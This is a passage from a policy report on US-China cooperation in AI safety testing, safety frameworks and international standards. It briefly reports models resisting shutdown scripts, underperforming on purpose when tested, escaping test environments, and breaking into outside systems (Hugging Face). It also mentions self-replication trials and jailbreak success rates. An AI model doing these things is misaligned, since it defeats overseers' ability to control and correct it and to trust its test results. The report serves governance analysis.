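chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then found the values that best fitted all the results and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, reasoning and maths, and giving maths more weight would have narrowed the gap.

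CAISI took sensible precautions against accusations of bias. It chose its tests before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also admitted that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts and its limits on how much text a model can produce. But CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret, so nobody in China can repeat that test, which produced one of the results most unfavourable to DeepSeek.

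Such evaluations can serve both safety and competition. The earlier American finding that jailbreaks nearly always worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 is clearly safety evidence, and DeepSeek could use it to fix the problem. V4's hacking score also matters for safety, because anyone can download the model. But CAISI's 2026 evaluation compares V4's price with that of an American model and gives no results for V4's safeguards. V4 was cheaper on five of seven sets of tasks, which is useful to buyers but has nothing to do with danger. The 2025 evaluation listed low adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings, which is even harder to justify as a safety concern. A Chinese official could reasonably read both evaluations as advice to buy American models. CAISI could make this less likely by publishing its results on safeguards separately from those on price and popularity.

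China can't easily test American models in the same way. A Chinese institute could download Llama or Gemma, but the strongest American models are closed, so it would have to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the company could read them. The United States therefore needs a joint test less than China does to learn about the other side's models, and it may ask for something else in return for taking part.

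### A first test for rivals

Fraud by AI agents in English and Mandarin would be a good subject for a first American-Chinese test. Both governments want fewer scams, and the network has already prepared tasks in both languages with simulated tools. The two institutes could test Mistral Large or another open-weight model from France, so that the results would not reflect on either country's AI industry. Each institute would run the test on its own computers, and the two would then exchange scores and logs.

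Before testing models together, the institutes would have to agree on what counts as a failure. Reviewers in the network's exercise disagreed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. They also found that the AI scorers were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, and Chinese reviewers would be well placed to find out why.

A simpler test could check whether a model gives equally reliable answers in the two languages. Institutes could also study ordinary agent errors, such as sending a message to the wrong person. Agents in the network's exercise failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English, so there would be plenty of failures to examine. This work would mainly teach each side how the other tests models, which would help if they later had to discuss a serious result. It would not reveal whether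 the newest models are dangerous.

Models' hacking ability is harder for rival states to test together. They could safely share public hacking puzzles, as the network did, but a strong model may already have been trained on the solutions. Measuring real danger requires new, difficult targets and sensitive elicitation techniques. The institutes would also need to compare logs to explain any difference in their scores, and those logs would contain working attacks.

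Chemical and biological tests raise the same problem in a worse form. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company, published results from DualChem, a test developed with the American institute that has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a possible danger. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Sharing the questions with a rival state would let its developers do so.

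According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute recommends that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber questions. The United States and China could follow the same rule and exchange only their conclusions, unless they found a private way to run each other's tests. But if they shared only conclusions and their scores differed by six points, as the Singaporean and American scores did in 2024, they would have no logs to compare. They might never learn that the scores differed only because one of them had cut the answers short.

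## Safety frameworks in the West and in China

A safety framework names the capabilities that would make an AI model dangerous and the steps a developer must take when a model has them. This makes test results useful by settling in advance how to respond to them. In the West each company writes its own framework, while China also has a national one from an official standards committee. Most of the text is public, so rival governments could compare the rules without exchanging secrets. The rules differ in how precise they are and in who, if anyone, enforces them.

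### How a framework works

A full framework has five parts: dangers, thresholds, tests, safeguards and a rule for stopping. A developer that names biological weapons as a danger might set as its capability threshold the ability to help a biology student make a known pathogen that only specialists could otherwise make. It then tests the model for this ability, perhaps with a laboratory study like the one Knight and Singer describe. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security for its weights. If the safeguards don't work well enough, the developer must withhold the model or stop training it.

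*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) treats a good framework as a set of if-then rules. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another. For instance, a company could promise that once a model can help with weapons, jailbreaks will work less than 1 percent of the time. None of the companies assessed in the paper had set such a figure.

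Writing a safety framework takes little original work. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (METR, 2025). METR waived its copyright, so a Chinese company could adopt the text as easily as an American one.

### The main documents

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, and neither had Mistral AI, a French signatory. Alibaba and DeepSeek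 had not signed.

Alibaba and DeepSeek did sign a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body, published in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed at first. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and disclose more about what their models can do. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds or to withhold a model that crossed one, which is the most important part of the Seoul commitments.

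The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI came closer to a Western framework in July 2025, when they published a risk management framework for other developers to adopt. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. A developer may release a model below the yellow line with ordinary precautions. If the model is between the lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control access. If it is past the red line, the developer must suspend development or release. The Shanghai AI Lab tested models against these lines and found none past a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

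China's national framework covers far more. The standards committee TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on Xinhua's Chinese site (新华网). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with false answers, biased training data, robots that injure people, and AI agents that exceed their permissions. It also classifies foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

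The three editions show Chinese officials taking loss of control increasingly seriously. The first, in 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and the second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The third describes behaviour that researchers and companies have already reported. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

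The best-known Western frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise them often, and not always to make them stricter. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues note that it explained the change at length. OpenAI became more cautious after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and training without live internet access.

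### Who enforces them

| Document | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | No official body |
| Chinese industry commitments | None | No regulator |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework | None | The developers that adopt it |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance, which regulators may follow | Companies, outside verifiers and regulators |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Voluntary in origin, but EU and Californian law now refer to such documents | Mainly the companies; also the EU's AI Office and the Californian authorities |

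Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). China's binding rules are separate. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the main rules for generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators may then inspect the training data and algorithms, and may require a security assessment before launch. Framework 3.0 also asks developers to check safety during training, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present.

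A Chinese official describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official, from the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional testing of safeguards, contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components. Rules for AI agents may soon become stricter, because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for their safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

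Western companies wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily, but the law has begun to regulate them. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The Californian rule also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague so that they are hard to break.

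In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord that calls for an internal safety team, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and adds little to what the leading companies had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. No Chinese developer signed. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that two weeks earlier, when American executives first called for coordination, a China Daily editorial compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before making the guest list.

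Voluntary rules can still change what companies do. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But OpenAI also sets those standards. Although its Safety Advisory Group may review a decision and a board committee oversees the process, the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues read lets the company's leaders accept any remaining risk.

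### Four dangers compared

The entries for Anthropic follow its 2026 policy except where the table gives another year. Those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow their 2025 texts.

| Document | Biological misuse | Cyber attack | Loss of control | AI-driven AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Company sets the threshold | Company sets the threshold | Company sets the threshold | Company sets the threshold |
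| Chinese industry commitments | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Yellow and red lines | Yellow and red lines | Lines for deception and self-copying | Lines for uncontrolled AI research |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Weapons knowledge, a named risk since 2024 | Names attacks by unskilled people and attacks that agents start themselves | Names deceiving testers, refusing commands and escaping from tests | Warns of self-accelerating improvement |
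| Anthropic | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | No formal threshold in the 2025 version | Sabotage by a model with wide access | Threshold for automated research |
| OpenAI | "High" for known threats, "Critical" for new ones | "High" and "Critical" levels | Studies several behaviours but sets no threshold | "Critical" if progress becomes five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
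| Google DeepMind | One level, for help in set scenarios | One level | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could evade control | Levels for faster and for automated research |

The United States and China list much the same dangers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column, finds in Framework 3.0 every catastrophic risk that Americans discuss. TC260's account of cyber attacks would fit easily into a Western framework. It describes agents that have a legitimate task, decide on their own to attack, and then carry out the attack.

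The larger difference is in what triggers action. Framework 3.0 grades risk by an AI system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. According to the column, there are five grades. The second edition introduced the grading principles, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Western thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, so a prototype that could design a pathogen would cross one before anyone outside the company had used it. The Chinese method might give the same prototype a lower risk grade because it has few users, even though someone could steal a single copy and misuse it.

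### What each document would require for a known biological weapon

Suppose a new model can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, what the developer must do depends on the threshold it chose, and a developer that never published a threshold has none to apply. The Chinese industry commitments require a signatory to look for the problem before release but do not specify what it must do if it finds one.

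The framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI would require the developer to determine whether the model had crossed the yellow or red line, considering its abilities together with who might misuse it and where it would run. If the model was past the yellow line, the developer could release it only with stronger safeguards and controlled access. If it was past the red line, the developer would have to suspend work or release.

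China's national framework treats an AI model as a risk to grade and reduce. Its first edition told developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, so its main defence begins before a model is trained. Regulators can also examine a model before a company launches it as a chatbot for the Chinese public. They might have no power to do so if the company only publishes the weights, because according to Zhao that may not count as providing a service.

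OpenAI's framework rates the ability to help with a known weapon as "High", so the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. It must halt further development only at "Critical", which covers dangers such as entirely new pathogens. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to protect the model's weights more strictly and make it very unlikely that people could reliably extract seriously harmful help. Its 2026 policy still treats known weapons as a threshold but no longer promises that the company will stop unilaterally. Google DeepMind would prepare an argument that the model was safe to release, and its framework lists measures that the company "may" take. None of the three current frameworks would require a company to stop training a model just because it could help with a known weapon.

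It is also unclear when a model has reached the threshold. Imagine a trial in which three groups of 60 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon:

| Help available | Volunteers who succeed |
|---|---|
| Published literature only | 3 of 60 (5 percent) |
| An existing open-weight model | 8 of 60 (13 percent) |
| The new model | 9 of 60 (15 percent) |

The new model triples the success rate compared with the literature, but improves it by less than two percentage points compared with a model anyone can already download. It would probably count as dangerous under OpenAI's 2025 text, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but might not for Google DeepMind, which compares a model with what is widely available now.

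Chance also makes the result hard to interpret. By the usual formula, the 95 percent margin for a difference between two success rates is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates and *n* is the size of each group. The ten-point gain over the literature has a margin of about 11 points, so the trial can't exclude the possibility that the model made no difference. With 300 volunteers in each group the margin would fall to about five points, but such a trial would be slow and expensive. A company that wanted to release the model and an official who wanted to stop it could both cite the smaller trial honestly.

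### An assessment of the Western frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that rates companies' risk management, published an assessment of the 12 frameworks that had come out of the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern that process, and these four areas count equally. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100 percent means it meets the highest standard. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

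Anthropic did best with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. Companies could score much higher by copying each other, because a framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent.

These scores are for written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from earlier work led by one of the study's authors. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the 2026 revision. The study includes no Chinese companies because none had published a framework, so the results can't show which country's developers are more careful.

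No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. Measures against loss of control were especially weak, with a median score of 6 percent. Only four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored at least 50 percent for a clear commitment to stop development if safeguards proved inadequate. Some thresholds had also become less precise. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI research moving twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024, but later referred only to "substantially accelerating" AI research.

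Stelling and colleagues also scored how firmly companies commit to sharing information with peers and governments. Anthropic and G42 scored highest, at 90 percent, because they said what they would share and with whom. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed protections above its basic standard, and to report worrying weapons capabilities to AI safety institutes and an industry forum. G42 promised to share threat intelligence with other companies and give fuller details to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Amazon scored 75 percent and Google DeepMind 50, while seven of the 12 companies scored 25 or less. OpenAI scored 10 percent because it mentioned working with governments but didn't specify what it would tell them.

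None of the recipients quoted in the study is a rival government, but a company's promise to inform its own government also matters for the incident channel. OpenAI, which would have had to make the first report on the Hugging Face break-in, had made no specific promise.

### Red lines from unofficial talks

Chinese and Western scientists have tried to write common limits themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks between unofficial experts. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met in Beijing and proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross. Each depends on at least one word that officials could interpret in different ways:

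| Red line, in summary | Unclear part | A case that could divide officials |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help | What counts as approval and help | A researcher tells a model to copy itself, and it does the rest alone |
| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | "Unduly" | An agent takes an administrator's password to finish its task |
| Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | "Substantially" | The trial with 60 volunteers in each group |
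| Being able to carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | "Serious" | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross another line | "Consistently" | A model that hides an ability in one test out of ten |

The first case came in December 2024, when researchers at Fudan University reported that an open-weight model from Meta had copied itself in half of their trials and one from Alibaba in 90 percent. They concluded that the models had crossed the red line on self-replication, but neither company withdrew its model. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had given them software tools to do it, so a critic could reply that humans had approved and helped.

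Replacing a vague word like "serious" with a number would help, but companies' numbers differ widely. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold for misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet xAI's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. If two American companies differ this much, American and Chinese officials are unlikely to reach the same figure by interpreting "serious" separately.

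The red lines are therefore too imprecise to serve as common thresholds, though they identify the right subjects. The group called for specific and verifiable red lines when it met in Shanghai in July 2025. For weapons, such a line would have to state the task, the skill of the people attempting it, the help the model is compared with, the size of the trial and the gain that counts as too much. For example, a model might cross the line if volunteers with a science degree complete a named laboratory task at least five percentage points more often with its help than with published literature alone, after allowing for chance. Experts who disagreed could then identify the figures they disputed.

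### Do the two sides mean the same thing?

Sceptics can argue that agreement on wording would hide deeper disagreements. The OhmyNews column makes this case, arguing that Americans fear a technology that escapes human control, while China fears one that escapes the order of state and society. Framework 3.0 covers illegal content and threats to ideology as well as rogue agents, and it lists American export controls among the risks. If the two governments agreed to reduce "AI safety risks", Beijing might therefore expect Washington to sell it more chips.

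This is a good reason to avoid broad terms, but a weaker objection to a narrow threshold. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. Developers in both countries also face some of the same failures. A month after the Hugging Face break-in, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times. Officials with different political philosophies can still agree that both events were dangerous.

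Different tests are a harder problem, because one country could use easier questions or put less effort into elicitation and conclude that its model was below a threshold that the other country would judge it to have crossed. Advocates of common thresholds reply that governments could publish the wording of the thresholds and keep their own dangerous test questions secret. That would be enough to reach an agreement, but each government would still need some evidence that the other was applying it. Both countries could separately test the same harmless model to provide part of that evidence, and verification methods would have to provide the rest.

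A common threshold would also affect the two countries differently. An American company with a closed model can filter answers, watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this for the copies people run themselves, a weakness that TC260 acknowledges. For a Chinese company, a rule that requires effective safeguards could therefore amount to a ban on open release above the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second edition of China's framework put much more emphasis on the risks of open models, though the government still generally supported open models. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a concession in return, or for a threshold high enough to exempt their current models.

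American companies have their own reason to want Chinese developers under the same rule. Several Western frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that it would then add little to the total risk, and Google DeepMind's framework allows similar comparisons. A single careless release in either country could therefore give companies in the other an excuse to weaken their safeguards.

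## AI safety in international standards bodies

A formal standard is a document in which national standards bodies agree on terms, requirements or test methods. Companies and China's TC260 can write safety frameworks on their own, but an international standard needs votes from many countries. The main committee for AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. American and Chinese experts have worked together there since its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. SC 42 has published a widely applicable standard for managing AI, but none for testing whether a frontier model is dangerous.

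### How SC 42 makes a standard

Each country joins through one national body. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, while the Chinese member is a government agency. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, which must vote on drafts, and 26 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

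A proposal for an ISO standard goes ahead if a simple majority of the participating members approve it and at least five actively support it and nominate experts. The experts form a working group and write drafts, acting as independent specialists rather than as delegates of their countries. After the committee has commented, all full members of ISO may vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final yes-or-no vote under the same rule may follow.

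The one-quarter rule makes it much easier to block a standard than to pass one. If only the 49 participating members voted and none abstained, 13 votes against (27 percent) would block a standard, while passing it would take 37 votes in favor. Neither the United States nor China can therefore block or impose a text alone. A country probably gains more influence by supplying the experts who write the first draft than by voting.

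The United States holds the most senior posts. ANSI runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael William Diab, is to chair the committee until the end of 2027. Another American leads the working group on data. Ning Sun of China leads the group on computational approaches, whose subjects include training efficiency. Both leaders of the testing group, which matters most for safety, are British.

China also has a national committee that mirrors SC 42. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and it held its 2025 plenary in Beijing in July, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

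### What a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 proves

In December 2023, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. A hospital that books appointments with a chatbot can hold the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models.

Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and provide the necessary staff and money. The organisation must then identify its AI risks, assess how its systems could affect people and society, and decide what to do about them. An annex lists 38 controls, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and telling users about incidents, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. It must also audit itself, correct any problems it finds, and have senior managers review these arrangements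 regularly.

An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certifier, who reads its records, interviews staff and checks that they follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers must know and do.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the certifier to test a model. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that raises volunteers' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. The certifier can check that the developer ran the trial, recorded the result and kept its promise. But the standard lets each organisation choose its own risk limits, so the certifier has no fixed figure for judging whether 20 points is too high. The developer could sell a model that raised success by 15 points without putting its certificate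 at risk. A small developer with a harmless model might fail certification because its records were untidy.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A rival government can infer from such a certificate that someone in the company is responsible for risk and keeps records. Both would help if the company had to report an incident, but neither shows what its models can do.

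### Standards for testing models

SC 42 is writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. Four parts are relevant here:

| Part | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project, August 2026 |
| 8 | Systems that generate text from prompts | Approved project with a working draft, June 2026 |

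Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing helps testers keep traceable and repeatable records, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*. Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation for all types of organisation, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2* (2026). Part 7 gives general guidance on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. All three parts apply to every kind of AI system.

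Part 8 comes closest to covering frontier models. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore presented it in April 2026 at an SC 42 meeting it hosted for more than 250 experts, which both the United States and China attended. The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* covers systems that take text and return text, so it would include the best chatbots. The risks it lists are false answers, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It does not mention help with weapons, or attacks that poison training data or reconstruct that data from a finished model. Its scope also doesn't obviously include agents that act through tools.

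Part 8 also would not settle how much testing is enough. The proposal deliberately sets no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. Two institutes that followed it could still publish different scores, as the American and Singaporean institutes did in 2024. The planned guidance on documentation would at least help them find out why their scores differed.

Part 8 could also involve China in work it has so far missed. The proposal draws on the joint tests that the network of AI safety institutes ran in 2024 and early 2025. China is not in that network, but it votes in SC 42, where its experts can comment on the methods and help change them.

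### The World Internet Conference's proposals

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 study proposes looser cooperation that could begin before any of these standards is ready. Countries would start by comparing test methods and running joint evaluations. They could then gradually explore mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's test results or certificates. The joint work could include shared test data, red teaming under controlled conditions, and tests of AI in cross-border infrastructure.

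The study proposes common fields for incident reports, covering what happened, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. Countries would also share near misses and agree on what to keep confidential. The study also calls for specialist contacts, criteria for escalating a case, and deadlines for responding. The American-Chinese incident channel still had none of these, as far as was publicly known. But the study doesn't suggest specific deadlines or thresholds, so negotiators would still have to set them, which is the hardest part.

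Mutual recognition is easiest for certificates that prove little. American and Chinese accreditation bodies, which supervise certifiers, already belong to international arrangements for accepting certificates for older management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality. Extending this to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, would carry little risk. The United States would take a much greater risk by accepting a Chinese laboratory's finding that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, because American officials would be relying on a test they had not seen. The study rightly puts recognition last, but it sets no conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

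The World Internet Conference, which convened the study, is close to the Chinese government. It began in 2014 as an annual event in Wuzhen, with the Cyberspace Administration of China among its organisers, and became an international organisation based in Beijing in 2022. Its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, who contributed to the study, is a former deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the project, and contributors from abroad included the British standards body and SaferAI, but the whole writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The proposals are therefore better evidence of what the Chinese government might accept than of what the two sides could agree on.

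### Readiness in 24 countries

The study also assesses how well 24 countries, including the United States and China, are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The researchers used public sources, mainly laws and official documents, to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country as of 31 August 2026. From the answers, they graded 22 indicators S (the best), A, B, C or D. Each grade has its own conditions, so a country can't make up for lacking something essential by doing well on something minor.

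The researchers treat an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". They don't give any country an overall score. The percentages below are shares of all grades in an area. For example, the first area has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 grades, and 51 percent of them were S or A.

| Area | Grades of S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
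| Institutions | 51% | Setting standards (16 countries) | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and training | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident and near-miss reporting (6) |
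| Technical safety | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

High-income countries got higher grades overall, but the grades measure formal arrangements more than protection. To get an A in setting standards, a country needs a national AI standard, participating membership of SC 42 and one other item, such as a plan for future standards. Adopting an international standard word for word counts as having a national one. A country could get an A without testing any models. The researchers answered "no" when they found no public evidence, which may have lowered the grades of secretive governments.

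The general pattern is still believable. Twice as many countries participate steadily in international bodies as have stable ways to share warnings and hold exercises across borders. Joining a committee takes little effort, but a useful warning requires companies to report their failures and a government to pass them on.

### Standards and national advantage

Governments care about standards partly because a company whose technology becomes the standard gets a head start, while its competitors have to adapt and sometimes pay to use its patents. Many American complaints about China's role in standards bodies concern the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Companies can take part in its work, but governments have the final say. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial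 recognition, and that developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy. That year Huawei also promoted a redesign of the internet's basic protocols at the ITU. Critics feared the redesign would give governments more control over users, and it did not win enough support.

Trade law makes these contests more important. Under the World Trade Organisation's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on any relevant international standards. It may depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security.

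In a well-known dispute, China failed to get its own wireless security standard adopted internationally. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use the standard, called WAPI. The United States objected that this was a trade barrier, and in 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely. It then submitted WAPI as an international standard to the committee that now includes SC 42. The members rejected it in 2006 and approved a rival standard from a US-based engineering institute.

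The duty to use international standards would probably be weaker for frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, and a model that runs in a foreign data centre looks more like a service. A government could also cite national security to justify almost any rule about dangerous capabilities.

American policy is openly competitive too. The Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy favoured voluntary standards led by industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration still preferred light rules but told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. When the administration renamed the American AI safety institute CAISI in 2025, it told the institute to help ensure American dominance of AI standards. CAISI has since started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

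Chinese commentators accuse Washington of seeking an advantage through international rules, as Americans accuse Beijing of doing. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, argued before the September talks that the United States wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, according to Asia Times (2026). China's own policy is to adopt foreign standards while promoting Chinese ones. A 2021 national plan aimed to adopt more than 85 percent of international standards as Chinese standards by 2025 and called for China to play a larger role in writing international standards.

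In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its stated purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI. Asia Times describes China's partners as mainly from the Global South. The organisation is not a standards committee, but its members could agree on a common position before a vote elsewhere. If enough of them took part in SC 42, they could block a standard there, though they would need many more allies to pass one.

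So far these rivalries have not stopped SC 42 from working. In the year to September 2025, the number of participating countries grew by about 15 percent, and the committee published eight documents and added 17 projects. Members passed resolutions unanimously at the October 2024 meeting in France unless otherwise noted, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The committee, which has an American chair, sent its business plan to a meeting of its parent body in Chengdu, China.

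This is good evidence that American and Chinese experts can still write documents together, but weaker evidence that they could agree on a rule that hurts one side. Countries have little reason to fight over a standard for keeping good company records. A standard that barred companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models would be a harder test, because many leading Chinese developers depend on open release.

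### How long a standard takes

SC 42 set up an advisory group on AI management in October 2019 and approved a project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The standard appeared 50 months after the group began. OpenAI's best language model in October 2019 was GPT-2, and by the time the standard appeared, GPT-4 had been on sale for nine months. The rules for certifiers took another 19 months, and the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 is not due until January 2028.

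The delay did limited harm because good management changes slowly, but a test goes out of date much faster. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Standards Norway training course for people who write standards, gives up to 36 months as the normal time for an ISO standard. A committee can skip some stages, but it still usually needs 12 weeks for the vote on the proposal, eight for translation and 12 for the main vote. That adds up to 32 weeks without any time for drafting, which is nearly as long as the eight months by which CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to trail the best American models.

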